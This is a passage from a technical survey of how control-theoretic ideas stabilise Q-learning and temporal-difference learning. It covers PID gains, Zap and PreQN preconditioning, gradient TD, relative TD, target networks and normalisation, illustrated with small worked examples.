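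The PID methods were tuned more extensively than the plain ones. On each Garnet problem, the plain methods had 25 possible learning-rate schedules. The PID methods had the same 25 for the proportional part, five for the integral part and seven for the derivative part, which makes 875 combinations before counting the settings for gain adaptation. This larger search may explain some of the PID methods' advantage, although the gap on Cliff Walk is probably too big for the search alone to explain.

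Another weakness of the sampled rule for adapting gains is that it can keep raising κp after the values are correct. It raises κp in proportion to δδ′, where δ′ is the TD error that the same transition would have had under the state's previous values. Both errors contain the same random reward and next state, so once the values are correct, δ and δ′ are equal and their product is positive whenever the outcome is random. This may be one reason why the best step sizes were so small, down to 10⁻⁸ for Q-learning on Cliff Walk. Bedaywi and colleagues report that small changes in the step size can greatly alter training, and that they have no convergence guarantee for gain adaptation.

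### Adding the maximum over actions

Bedaywi and colleagues left the convergence of PID Q-learning unproved, because Q-learning is a switched system and the eigenvalue tests don't cover it.

Lee (2026), in *Spectral Analysis of Heavy-Ball Q-Value Iteration*, has since analysed part of this problem, value iteration on Q-values with a proportional term and a derivative (momentum) term. Lee examines when momentum lowers the worst-case growth rate over all the orders in which the best actions can switch. An error shared equally by all Q-values behaves the same way whichever actions are best, so Lee can calculate its decay exactly. With κp = 1, momentum speeds up this decay only if κd is between 0 and γ². For example, at γ = 0.99, setting κd = 0.81 lowers the decay factor per iteration from 0.99 to 0.9.

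The remaining errors are the differences between Q-values. Lee proves that if these shrink strictly faster than the shared error under every order of switching, a small enough momentum improves the worst case. The theorem gives no bound on how small the momentum must be, and its condition is stricter than necessary. The two alternating states fail the condition because both kinds of error shrink by a factor of 0.99, yet κd = 0.81 lowers both factors to 0.9.

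Lee gives two numerical examples. In the first, with two states, two actions and γ = 0.95, the error after 120 sweeps was 0.028 without momentum and about 10⁻¹⁰ with a momentum of 0.6, because the shared error was multiplied by 0.80 per sweep instead of 0.95. The second was Taxi, a standard task with 500 states, with γ = 0.99 and κp = 0.5. After 100 sweeps, the error was 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ without momentum and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with it, and both methods found the same policy. Without momentum, 61% of any shared error would have remained after those 100 sweeps, so Taxi had practically none and doesn't test the part of the theory that Lee could solve exactly.

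Lee's argument does not carry over directly to learning from samples. If the data cover some state-action pairs more than others, an error that starts out equal everywhere does not stay equal. He leaves that case open.

Sharifi Kolarijani and colleagues (2025), in *Control and Reinforcement Learning through the Lens of Optimization*, take a more general approach and add safeguards that make almost any accelerated update converge. In planning, the program checks the residual after each step. If the residual exceeds a preset limit that decreases over time, the program discards the step and does an ordinary sweep instead. In Q-learning, the program limits how far the accelerated update can differ from the ordinary one and multiplies the difference by a weight that fades to zero. Both methods provably converge to the correct values when those values are stored in a table. The safeguards protect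 against badly chosen gains, but they don't guarantee that good gains will help, because the guaranteed speed in planning is no better than that of value iteration and the safeguarded Q-learning eventually becomes ordinary Q-learning.

### The one-weight example

All these guarantees apply only to tabular methods, except for an extension of Lee's planning result to certain linear approximators. Bedaywi and colleagues leave function approximation to future work. The one-weight example, where two states have values w and 2w, shows a limit of PID control when states share weights.

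When training uses only the step from state 1 to state 2, with γ = 0.99, the TD error is 0.98w and pushes w in the wrong direction. A positive proportional gain acts like a change in the learning rate, so it cannot stop the growth. The derivative term can slow the growth if κd is negative. With κp = 1, κd = −0.5 and α = 0.1, w grows by 7.6% per update, compared with 9.8% without the derivative term, but it still diverges.

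The integral term doesn't help either. During any slow change, the derivative term is negligible and z is close to the average TD error, so the total update is about κp + κI times the ordinary one. If that sum is positive, the update still goes in the wrong direction, and the equation for μ always has a solution above 1. A negative sum would reverse this update, but also the helpful updates from state 2. With data from both states, w diverges once state 1's share exceeds 0.039, the same threshold as without a controller.

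PID control keeps the correct solution as the resting point of learning because, at steady state, it multiplies every state's residual by the same number. For the same reason, it cannot reverse a slow drift. The H2 and H-infinity controllers can avoid this limitation by weighting the current and next values differently, but doing so introduces bias. To stabilise learning without moving the resting point, a controller has to combine the residuals of different states in different proportions, so that a correction at one state accounts for its effect on the others.

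## Correcting the update with matrix gains and extra states

A PID controller cannot stabilise the one-weight example because it strengthens or weakens every state's correction equally. The methods below estimate how a change in the weights will change the errors, then use that estimate to choose the direction of the update.

Let f be the average update, δ∇Q averaged over the data. Ordinary Q-learning moves the weights along f. A matrix gain G changes the rule to

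θ ← θ + αGf

Multiplying the update f by an invertible matrix gain G does not change the learner's resting points, because Gf is zero exactly when f is zero. The gain affects only whether and how fast the learner reaches a resting point, whereas corrective rewards move the resting point.

In the one-weight example, f = aw, where a = 1.02d − 0.04 and d is the share of data from state 1. The gain is a single number. If it is positive, w still grows whenever a is positive, so a stabilising gain has to be negative exactly when a is positive.

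With linear features, TD learning and fitted Q-iteration differ only in their gain. Fitted Q-iteration fits the weights completely to one set of frozen targets before computing new ones. Wu (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, showed that both algorithms solve the same system of equations with different matrix gains, which numerical analysts call preconditioners. As a result, one can converge where the other fails.

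### PreQN: cancelling the kernel within a batch

Achiam and colleagues wanted each Q-value to move a fraction α of the way to its own target, as it would in a table. The kernel K gets in the way by spreading each correction to other pairs. Their algorithm PreQN (preconditioned Q-networks) solves

KZ = δ

for the transitions in the current batch, and then uses the numbers Z in place of the TD errors δ.

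Suppose two state-action pairs have a kernel with rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and TD errors of 1 and 0. The ordinary update raises the first value by α and the second by 0.8α, even though the second has no TD error. Solving for the Z that the kernel maps to the TD errors gives 2.78 and −2.22. Using these in place of the TD errors raises the first value by α and leaves the second unchanged.

If the batch has no exact solution, PreQN uses the least-squares solution. It then compares the actual change in the batch's Q-values with the TD errors, and shortens the step until the cosine of the angle between the two vectors exceeds a threshold just below 1.

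The one-weight example shows a gap in this scheme. If the batch contains only state 1, K is the number 1 and Z equals δ, so w grows by 0.98αw as before. The step check passes because state 1's value moves exactly as intended, but the problem is at state 2, which is outside the batch.

With both states in the batch, correcting the errors would mean raising state 1's value by 0.98w and lowering state 2's by 0.02w. But the values share one weight, so state 2's value always moves twice as far as state 1's, in the same direction. The least-squares compromise would raise w by 0.188αw, but here the step check prevents that growth. The cosine is 0.43 at every step length, so the program rejects the update however short it makes the step, and w doesn't change.

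For any mixture of the two states, solving for Z amounts to dividing the ordinary update by the mean squared gradient. This divisor is always positive, so the threshold for growth stays at d = 0.039.

A larger network can more easily reduce several errors at once, but PreQN still does not correct for how an update generalises to state-action pairs outside the batch. The pair that supplies the next value is often missing from a random batch.

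Achiam and colleagues tested PreQN in 2019 on five simulated-robot tasks in MuJoCo against TD3 and SAC, two standard actor-critic methods, with seven random seeds each. PreQN used one critic, plain gradient steps and no target network. It did better on some tasks, including Swimmer and Ant, and worse on Hopper. These are good results for a method without the usual stabilisers, although these tasks are no longer a hard test in 2026.

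PreQN worked best with sine units and occasionally diverged with ReLU units. Lowering the learning rate stopped the divergence but noticeably reduced performance. Kernels were measured before training for networks of many shapes, and ReLU networks commonly had the largest off-diagonal entries relative to the diagonal. Networks with sine units generalised less aggressively. PreQN also ran more than 50% slower than SAC, because it needs a separate gradient for every transition in the batch and must solve the system for Z.

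The update equals an existing method, the natural gradient, when both use the same samples. The natural gradient measures the length of a step by how far the outputs move instead of the weights. This equivalence may explain why earlier researchers had found natural-gradient Q-learning stable without target networks.

### Zap Q-learning: choosing the decay rate

PreQN tries to undo the kernel and leaves bootstrapping alone. Zap Q-learning, which Adithya Devraj and Sean Meyn introduced in 2017, takes account of both. Let A be the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to the weights, which says how the average update will change if the weights move. Zap uses the gain −A⁻¹:

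dθ/dt = −A⁻¹f

By the chain rule, the average update f then changes at the rate A × (−A⁻¹f) = −f, so it decays as e⁻ᵗ regardless of the kernel, the data or the discount factor.

In the one-weight example, A is the number a, so the gain is −1/a and w changes at the rate −w. When the learner trains only on state 1, a is 0.98 and the gain is about −1.02. The TD error is positive, but the learner lowers w because that shrinks the error. At α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 0.9, so w falls from 1 to 0.00003 after 100 updates.

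At d = 0.0392 the number a is 0 and has no inverse. *Zap Q-learning with Nonlinear Function Approximation* (Chen, Devraj and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem with a regularised gain, which for one weight is −a/(ε + a²) with a small positive ε. The correction never changes sign, and the denominator is never zero. Close to the critical share, though, the gain has almost no effect. With ε = 0.01 and d = 0.04, w decays at a rate of 0.00006.

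The program doesn't know A, so it estimates A from samples. For each transition, it computes the product of ∇Q(s,a) with γ∇max Q(s′,a′) − ∇Q(s,a), plus a term with second derivatives, and keeps a running average of the results. This average has to settle faster than the weights move. A wrong sign in the estimate would push the weights the wrong way.

Chen and colleagues proved that with neural networks and the maximum over actions, Zap drives f to zero, under several conditions:

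- The data come from a policy that ignores the current weights. This excludes the usual practice of mostly taking the best-rated action.
- The weights stay bounded. The theorem assumes this, and the team can verify it easily only for linear features.
- The Q-function is smooth in the weights, and f grows without limit as the weights do.
- Away from a solution, no version of A, including the mixtures possible at points where the best action changes, multiplies f to zero.

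For the weights themselves to converge, the solution must also be unique. A network with hidden units almost never has a unique solution, because swapping two units changes the weights but not the Q-values.

The maximum can break the fourth condition even in the small example, if the agent is allowed to leave state 2. With a reward of −1, ordinary Q-learning reaches the true value, w = −1, from any start below its other resting point at about 1.02. Under Zap, any positive w moves towards 1.02, the only positive value where f is zero. At that point the learner values staying in state 2 at 2.04, although staying earns no reward. A gain that makes every resting point attractive also draws the learner to false ones that ordinary Q-learning would leave.

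With a reward of +1, ordinary Q-learning diverges because it has no resting point. Zap pushes w down when it is positive and up when it is negative, so w gets stuck at 0. This is better than divergence, but 0 is not a solution, because the average update there is still 1 and the true value of state 1 is also 1.

The experiments used Mountain Car, Acrobot and CartPole, with fully connected networks of several sizes and 50 runs per setting. Chen and colleagues aimed to test stability rather than reach top scores, and they report quick convergence that depended little on network size. They needed a constant learning rate for the first two tasks and a decreasing one for CartPole. The networks used leaky ReLUs, which have a kink at 0, so they do not meet the smoothness condition.

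The main obstacle is the size of the matrix A, which has a row and a column for every weight. Varga and colleagues trained a 2,500-neuron network on CartPole with about 15,000 weights, so its A would have about 225 million entries. For a network with a million weights, A would have a trillion. The computation needed to invert A grows with the cube of the number of weights. Chen and colleagues inverted it only once every 50 updates and left out the second derivatives, and neither change reduced performance. Both changes help with a small network, but a large network's A is too big even to store.

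### Replacing the inverse with two extra vectors

*Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* proposes Zap Zero, an algorithm that avoids inverting A. It moves the weights along −v, where v solves Av = f. To find v, it keeps two extra vectors, each with one entry per weight, and a fast inner feedback loop adjusts them until Av = f.

For a single weight, the matrix of the inner loop has rows (0, −a) and (a, −1). Its diagonal sums to −1 and its determinant is a², so by the two-by-two test the loop is stable whether a is positive or negative. The controller can therefore be designed without knowing in advance which way the plant will respond.

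However, the inner loop can be slow. If all the data come from state 2, a is −0.04 and the slower of the two errors decays at a rate of only 0.0016. The weights must change even more slowly, or they will follow an out-of-date v.

Multiplying a sampled A by a vector takes little more than one inner product, so Zap Zero avoids storing the matrix. The 2023 proof assumes a fixed data-gathering policy and an A that is invertible everywhere and varies continuously with the weights, but in Q-learning A jumps whenever the best action changes. The paper still presents the method as applicable to Q-learning, and suggests that the weaker conditions of the Zap theorem could be used to extend the proof.

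### Gradient TD and its second learner

Gradient TD methods, which Richard Sutton and colleagues began to develop in 2008, also add states, but only to perform gradient descent on the mean squared projected Bellman error. This error measures the size of f and is zero exactly where f is zero.

Its gradient multiplies two averages over the data, and one sampled transition cannot supply both. The remedy is a second learner h that predicts the average TD error at each state. In the variant called GTD2, each transition updates both learners:

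- The second learner moves its prediction h(s) towards the observed δ.
- The value estimate moves along h(s) × (∇V(s) − γ∇V(s′)), which includes the gradient of the next value that ordinary TD learning leaves out.

In the one-weight example, the second learner predicts an error of h at state 1 and 2h at state 2. On average, w changes at the rate −ah and h changes at the rate aw − Ch, where C = 4 − 3d is the mean squared gradient.

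To show that both numbers go to zero, consider E = ½(w² + h²). Its rate of change is

w(−ah) + h(aw − Ch) = −Ch²

The two terms containing aw cancel, and what is left is never positive, so E never increases, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Control engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. E can stay constant only while h is 0, and h cannot stay at 0 unless aw is 0 too. So w goes to 0 for every nonzero a. With data from state 1 alone and α = 0.1, w and h spiral towards 0, shrinking by about 4.6% per update.

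Lim and Lee (2023), in *Backstepping Temporal Difference Learning*, started from the Lyapunov function and derived the algorithm from it, where earlier researchers had started from an objective. Backstepping is a standard way to design controllers for a chain of two systems, where the state of the second is the input to the first. It goes in three steps:

1. Pretend that the value weights are an input the designer can set freely, and choose a setting that would make the second learner's weights decay. Lim and Lee choose η times those weights, for some constant η.
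2. Call the gap between the actual value weights and this ideal setting z.
3. Choose the real update of the value weights so that the sum of the squares of h and z never rises.

The resulting algorithm converges for every η if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable rate, and setting η = 0 gives GTD2. The same framework yields versions of TDC, a relative of GTD2 that keeps the ordinary TD update and subtracts the correction h(s)γ∇V(s′).

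Lim and Lee tested five values of η on Baird's example, Boyan's chain and a random walk with three sets of features, averaging 100 runs. The errors stayed small on Baird's example, where ordinary off-policy TD diverges. GTD2 did best there, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.100 for the worst setting, but the spread was ±0.6, so that ranking could easily be chance. On the other four problems, the largest value of η, 0.5, did best.

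There is also reason to expect little from η, because the average equations that Lim and Lee derive don't contain it when written in terms of h and z. η only sets how the learner computes its value weights from h and z, and how much noise enters in the process.

The guarantee does not cover speed, and gradient TD can be very slow. The table gives the rate at which w changes in the one-weight example, as a multiple of w, for different shares of data from state 1. A negative rate means that w shrinks. For the methods with a second learner, the rates assume that this learner has caught up with w.

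| Method | Gain | All state 1 | Half and half | All state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD | 1 | +0.98 | +0.47 | −0.04 |
| PreQN without its step check | 1/C | +0.98 | +0.19 | −0.01 |
| Zap | −1/a | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| GTD2 and TDC | −a/C | −0.96 | −0.09 | −0.0004 |
| TDRC with β = 1 | (1−a)/(C+1) | +0.01 | +0.07 | −0.008 |

With data from state 2 alone, ordinary TD is stable and GTD2 converges 100 times more slowly. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when the values are stored in a table. The slowest error decays at a rate of 1−γ under Q-learning and at most (1−γ)² under GQ-learning, the gradient version of Q-learning. At γ = 0.99, those rates are 0.01 and at most 0.0001.

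TDRC, in the last row, was developed to address the weaknesses of TDC. It adds a penalty of strength β that pulls the second learner's weights towards 0, which makes the method behave more like ordinary TD. Researchers have found that β = 1 works well across many problems, but it fails on the one-weight example. With data from state 1 alone, the penalty halves the predicted error from 0.98w to 0.49w. The correction is then 1.98 × 0.49w = 0.970w, slightly too small to cancel the ordinary TD update of 0.98w, so w grows slowly. Any β below a = 0.98 would restore stability here.

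### Does gradient TD reach deep Q-learning?

Lim and Lee's proofs cover linear features and a fixed policy, and they leave nonlinear networks to future work. With the maximum, the sum of squares is not guaranteed to fall, because the best action can change. GQ-learning does have convergence results with the maximum, under conditions much like Zap's, but it can also settle at false resting points, as Zap can. In the example with the option to leave and a reward of −1, descending f² from any positive w also leads to 1.02.

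*A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) redefined the objective so that both learners can be neural networks. The resulting algorithm was more stable across runs and less sensitive to its settings than competing algorithms on four control tasks.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) extended that objective from one-step targets to λ-returns, which are weighted averages of targets that bootstrap after one step, two steps, three steps and so on. The constant λ sets how quickly the weights shrink as the targets get longer. The paper's algorithm, QRC(λ), is TDRC with the maximum in its target, and it learns from each transition as it arrives, without a replay buffer.

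QRC(λ) beat two other methods that learn this way, Q(λ) and StreamQ, in every game of MinAtar, a set of five miniature Atari games, using 30 seeds. The comparison with Q(λ), the ordinary semi-gradient method, is more informative because both algorithms had the same search over learning rates and λ. The gain over Q(λ) comes from the gradient correction. StreamQ ran with its published settings.

These agents learn from their own fresh experience, which is close to on-policy, so the ordinary method is least likely to diverge there. The scores show that the correction can help learning, but give little evidence about whether it would have stopped the blow-ups that Bu and colleagues saw with heavy replay. Elelimy and colleagues also put the same idea into PPO, a policy-learning method, and did clearly better on two of four simulated robots and about equally well on the other two, with no extra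 running time. The penalty on the second learner mattered a great deal in these robot tests, but less in the MinAtar games.

They note that nobody had proved convergence for TDC with nonlinear approximation. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) has since sketched a proof for a network whose last layer learns separately from the rest, assuming independent samples and a fixed policy. The proof does not cover the maximum over actions in Q-learning.

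The strongest evidence at a larger scale comes from *Gradient Iterated Temporal-Difference Learning* (Vincent, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2026). Iterated TD learning trains a sequence of Q-functions at once, each fitting targets computed from the one before. Those targets move during training, and the new method includes their gradients in the update. It learned about as fast as semi-gradient methods on several benchmarks, including Atari games, which no earlier gradient TD method had managed. Slow learning was the long-standing objection to gradient TD methods, so this result makes them a practical option for deep Q-learning, although the guarantees still come from simpler settings.

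### Relative TD: subtracting a baseline

Another way to change the loop is to deal with the error that all Q-values share. When γ is close to 1, this is the slowest error to decay in tabular Q-learning, at a rate of only 1−γ. Adding the same number to every Q-value changes no decision, so the learner doesn't need to get that number right.

Relative methods subtract a baseline from every TD error. The baseline is a constant κ times a weighted average of the current Q-values. In the two-room example, with γ = 0.9, κ = 1 and equal weights, the Q-values settle at 0.97 and 1.77 in room A and at 3.77 and −0.03 in room B. Every value is 16.23 too low, but the differences between them are unchanged. The error shared by all the Q-values decays at a rate of 1.1 instead of 0.1.

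The baseline is the same for all transitions, unlike the corrective rewards of Varga and colleagues, so it changes neither the horizon nor the ranking of actions in tabular Q-learning.

Devraj and Meyn proved that relative Q-learning works for a table with the maximum included, and *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* reports very fast convergence on a six-state route-finding problem at γ = 0.999 and 0.9999. The theory for function approximation is new. *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis of Relative Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sakha, Kamalapurkar and Meyn, 2026) covers linear features with a fixed policy and on-policy data. The method is stable for every κ ≥ 0 and every γ below 1 if the baseline averages the Q-values over the same distribution as the data. The program can keep that average as an extra state. Under a mild condition on the features, the error from random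 sampling also stays bounded as γ approaches 1, whereas under ordinary TD it can grow without limit.

A different baseline can make a stable learner unstable. Suppose the agent visits only one state, which leads back to itself and has the value w, while the baseline uses a state it never visits, with the value −2w. At γ = 0.99, the ordinary update shrinks w at a rate of 0.01. The baseline term adds 2κw, so w grows for any κ above 0.005. Sakha and colleagues prove more generally that this instability can arise when the features can represent a constant over the visited pairs but extrapolate it to a negative average under the baseline's distribution.

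They also show that with function approximation, the learned values may differ from the ordinary TD solution by more than a constant, which can change the ranking of actions.

Their theorems don't cover off-policy data, where the one-weight example suggests that the baseline helps only in some cases. With the baseline taken over the data and κ = 1, w shrinks for every mixture of the two states, because an error in w pushes both values in the same direction. But if a mirror image of the two states, with values −w and −2w, is added and visited equally often, the average Q-value is 0 for every w, and so is the baseline. Training on the steps out of the first state of each pair then makes w grow by 0.98αw per update, as it did without a baseline.

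Sakha and colleagues name Q-learning as future work.

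## Target networks and normalisation as rival stabilisers

Few people who train deep Q-networks use the controllers described so far. Most use a target network, normalisation layers in the Q-network, or both. Neither technique came from control theory, but control theory helps explain when each one works.

### The target network as a second loop

A target network splits training into two nested loops. The inner loop trains the Q-network to fit targets computed by a frozen copy of it. The outer loop updates the copy with the Q-network's current weights, which changes the targets.

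While the copy is frozen, Θ₂ is 0 in the two-state model, so the inner loop is stable. Varga and colleagues similarly explain that learning can become unstable if the target changes faster than the estimate, and that freezing the copy prevents this. But the protection lasts only until the next refresh.

The one-weight example shows what happens then. Let w̄ be the copy's weight, and train only on the step from state 1 to state 2 at γ = 0.99. The target is 1.98w̄, a fixed number, and w settles there. Then the program refreshes the copy, the target becomes 1.98 times larger, and w follows it again. With learning rate α and m updates between refreshes, each refresh multiplies w by 1.98 − 0.98(1−α)ᵐ. At α = 0.1 the growth is:

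| Updates between refreshes | w multiplies at each refresh by | Growth per update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.098 | 9.8% |
| 10 | 1.64 | 5.1% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.98 | 0.007% |

With 10,000 updates between target network refreshes, w takes about 210,000 updates to grow a millionfold, compared with 148 for plain Q-learning. The delay slows the divergence but does not stop it, so a short run may end before the divergence is noticeable.

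### Delay can cure or harm

For a single weight, the effect of any refresh period follows from two numbers. Let A be the factor by which a complete fit to the frozen targets multiplies the error, and let r be the share of the remaining fitting error that survives one update. Then m updates between refreshes multiply the error by

A + rᵐ(1−A)

In the table above, A is 1.98 and r is 0.9. With several weights, A and r become matrices and the formula has the same form.

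A target network can remove an instability that no learning rate can. One example has two weights, p and q, and two states with values p and 2q. All rewards are 0. State 1 leads to a state with discounted value −2(p+q), and state 2 leads to one with discounted value 4(p+q). The data contain no steps out of those next states. Without a target network, p changes in proportion to −3p − 2q and q in proportion to 8p + 4q. The diagonal coefficients, −3 and 4, sum to +1, so the weights spiral outwards at every learning rate.

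A complete fit to frozen targets instead sets p to −2(p̄+q̄) and q to 2(p̄+q̄). These sum to 0, so all the next targets are 0, and the second fit brings both weights to the correct value. Under ordinary learning, q moves faster than p because state 2 has the larger gradient. Freezing the targets gives p time to catch up. If every update trains on both states at α = 0.1, the weights still grow when the targets are refreshed every five updates. Refreshing every six updates is just enough to stop the growth, and refreshing every 20 roughly halves the error with each refresh.

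Delaying target updates can also destroy stability. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* gives an example close to the one-weight problem. State 1 has the value θ and leads to state 2, which has the value −10θ and leads back to itself. The discount factor is 0.9, and 99% of the data come from state 1. A positive θ makes the target for state 1 strongly negative, so each update pushes θ towards its correct value, 0. At α = 0.1, ordinary Q-learning reaches 0 in one update, but fitting θ completely to a fixed target overshoots and multiplies θ by −4.03.

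The formula fills in the periods between these two extremes. A factor above 1 in size means divergence:

| Updates between refreshes | Factor at α = 0.1 | Factor at α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −8.0 |
| 2 | −0.80 | −0.88 |
| 3 | −1.44 | −6.5 |
| 4 | −1.96 | −2.1 |
| Unlimited | −4.03 | −4.03 |

At the lower learning rate, training converges with refresh periods of one or two updates and diverges with all longer ones. At the higher rate, it converges only with a period of two. Convergence depends on how much of the fit the learner completes before the next refresh. At α = 0.01, training converges with periods of up to 25 updates because the learner covers less than about 40% of the distance to the overshooting fit before each refresh.

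### The maximum turns learning into a switched system

None of these examples has a choice of actions. With the maximum in the target, the matrix A changes whenever the best action changes, so stability depends on products of different matrices. Suppose one rule turns the pair (x, y) into (2y, 0) and another turns it into (0, 2x). Applying either rule repeatedly brings any pair to (0, 0) in two steps, but alternating them can double the nonzero number at every step, from (0, 1) to (2, 0), (0, 4) and (8, 0).

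The joint spectral radius measures this worst case. It is the limit, as k grows, of the k-th root of the largest norm among all products of k matrices from the set. For the two rules above it is 2, although each matrix has only zero eigenvalues. If the joint spectral radius is below 1, the error decays exponentially under every order of switching.

Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, uses the joint spectral radius to analyse target networks with linear features. The current best action in a state may differ from the best action at the solution, but this adds no extra term to the error equation, because the difference between the two maxima lies between the smallest and largest differences for any single action and so equals some weighted average of them. At each step, the error therefore follows a linear rule whose matrix is a weighted average of the matrices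 for fixed policies. Averaging cannot raise the joint spectral radius, so it is enough to examine one matrix per policy.

Lee (2026) proves in *Switching Theory for Q-Learning* that tabular Q-learning passes this test, with a radius below 1, if the data cover every state-action pair and the learning rate is below 1. The radius also equals the growth rate of the worst single policy, so switching between policies adds no risk of divergence. Neither result holds in general with function approximation.

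With a refresh period of one update, the method Lee analyses is ordinary linear Q-learning. As the period grows, the method approaches projected value iteration, which fits the weights completely to each set of frozen targets. This requires a learning rate low enough for the fit to converge. Lee proves that if the joint spectral radius of projected value iteration is below 1, the method converges to an exact solution of the projected Bellman equation for every sufficiently long period. If the radius of ordinary Q-learning is below 1, the method converges with a period of one update.

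Periods in between need to be checked separately, because they may be unstable when both extremes are stable, or stable when both extremes are unstable, as the period of two is in the right-hand column of the table. The theorem also doesn't give the minimum period that is long enough, which was six updates in the two-weight example.

A joint spectral radius above 1 does not prove divergence, because the sequence of updates that would cause it may never occur. In another example from *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, a single state has two actions with the values θ and −2θ. Each update multiplies θ by 0.397 when θ is positive and by −1.304 when it is negative, so the joint spectral radius is 1.304. But multiplying a negative θ by −1.304 makes it positive, and it then stays positive, so this update happens at most once and learning always converges.

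The radius is also hard to compute. Ten states with four actions each have about a million policies, and the problem is NP-hard for general sets of matrices, so no efficient method is known. Lee found an efficient calculation for tables, but the theory gives no practical way to check a deep network before training. The theory also describes average updates, and with a constant learning rate, random sampling leaves some error even when the average converges. Lee's bound on that error for tables is proportional to the square root of the learning rate.

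### Moving the copy gradually

Many programs move the target network's weights a small fraction β of the way towards the current weights after every update. Lee proves that if projected value iteration has a radius below 1, the algorithm converges for every sufficiently small positive β. When β is close to 1, the algorithm inherits the stability of ordinary Q-learning only if the program updates the current network before it moves the target network. In the opposite order, the target network lags one step behind, and stability must be checked separately.

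Gradual copying can work even where Lee's condition fails. In the example with the value −10θ, projected value iteration and periodic copying with three or more updates at α = 0.1 both diverge, but gradual copying converges for every β above 0 and up to 1. A slowly moving copy goes only a little way towards the overshooting fit, much as small sampled steps stayed stable with PID gains that made planning diverge. Gradual copying does not help in the one-weight example, because the fit lies in the wrong direction, and w still grows by about 0.5% per update at β = 0.005.

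*Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) makes the target-update period continuously adjustable by averaging the results of all possible periods, with weights that shrink geometrically. A parameter λ sets the average period, 1/(1−λ), so λ = 0 gives ordinary Q-learning and λ near 1 approaches projected value iteration. The infinite average reduces to one matrix gain, the inverse of (1−λ)I + λαC, where C holds the average products of the features and I is the identity matrix. The target network is therefore closely related to the matrix gains of the previous section, but it does not require a matrix.

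### What earlier guarantees gave up

Before Lee's result, proofs for target networks changed the algorithm or assumed more about the features. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) adds two projections and a penalty η to a gradually updated target network. The projections pull the weights back whenever they leave a large ball around 0. They matter for the proof but rarely act in practice. The penalty pulls the weights towards 0, which changes the solution the algorithm reaches.

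In the one-weight example with data from state 1 alone, the penalised fit sets w to 1.98w̄/(1+η), so any η above 0.98 makes w shrink. As in regularised Q-learning, the penalty also shrinks values that ordinary learning would have learned correctly.

Zhang and colleagues give a reasonable defence of the penalty. The unpenalised solution can be arbitrarily wrong when the data come from a policy far from the one under evaluation and the features cannot represent the true values. They prove a bound on the error of the penalised solution. Methods that converge exactly to the unpenalised projected solution, such as Lee's, can therefore give a bad answer.

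Lee recounts other proofs with different limitations. Zaiwei Chen, John-Paul Clarke and Siva Theja Maguluri combined a target network with truncation, which cuts off estimates beyond a fixed limit, and their guarantee holds only up to an approximation error. The one-weight example suggests how such an error can arise. If the learner caps the next value at 100, w stops growing at 99, but the true value is 0. Fengdi Che and colleagues assumed over-parameterised features, meaning more features than the data need, and mainly studied the evaluation of a fixed policy. Mattie Fellows and colleagues allowed nonlinear networks under smoothness and conditioning assumptions.

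Lee needs none of these additions but has to assume that the spectral condition holds, which it may not with off-policy data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the same point about target networks that refresh only after a complete fit. They make the learner follow value iteration but do not change where value iteration leads. With linear features and on-policy data, each complete fit shrinks the error by at least the factor γ, but with off-policy data the fitting step can undo that contraction.

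### The price of delay

A long period makes the outer loop resemble value iteration, but each outer step then takes many updates. For a table in which every update trains all entries, Lee's worst-case factor per period is γ + (1−γ)(1−α)ᵐ. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the number of updates needed to cut the error to 1% is:

| Updates between refreshes | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,603 |
| 10 | 7,050 |
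| 100 | 45,900 |
| 1,000 | 459,000 |

Tabular Q-learning gains nothing from a target network's delay because it is stable without it. In a deep network, the benefits of some delay usually outweigh the drawbacks, as the lower rates of value inflation in target Q-learning on Atari showed. But the right update period depends on the learning rate, the network and the data, and nobody can determine it in advance.

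Researchers have tried to make target networks use less memory or stay more up to date. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) describes a method by Vincent and colleagues in which the Q-network and its target network share every layer except the last. *Memory Merge DQN* (2026) builds the target network by merging several recent versions of the Q-network, with extra weight on the newest. It also adds layer normalisation, because versions whose hidden activations differ in scale would merge badly. Its baseline is an ordinary DQN with no normalisation and a different activation function, so a gain over that baseline could come from the merging, the normalisation or the activation function.

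### Why normalisation stabilises learning

Layer normalisation acts on one input at a time. It subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so the vector it passes on has the same length whatever the input.

Normalising the features limits how strongly an update can generalise. If the last hidden layer produces feature vectors of length 1 and we consider only the output weights, the kernel entry K(x,x) is 1, and K(x′,x) is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, so it is at most 1. In the test for a single transition, the error changes by the factor 1 − α(1 − γK(x′,x)), so it shrinks for every transition and every γ below 1. In the one-weight example, normalisation turns both features, 1 and 2, into 1. An update on state 1 then moves the target 0.99 times as far as the estimate, and w decays. The two states can no longer have different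 values, but a wide network has enough directions in its feature space to represent different values.

Normalisation also removes the effect that made extreme actions dangerous. In a ReLU layer without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the activations, and normalisation cancels the doubling. Yue and colleagues chose layer normalisation for this reason, and it prevented divergence even when they kept only 1% of the transitions in the robot datasets. Hussing and colleagues divided the critic's last feature vector by its length. This let their agents learn with many updates per step without periodic resets, even on the difficult simulated dog tasks.

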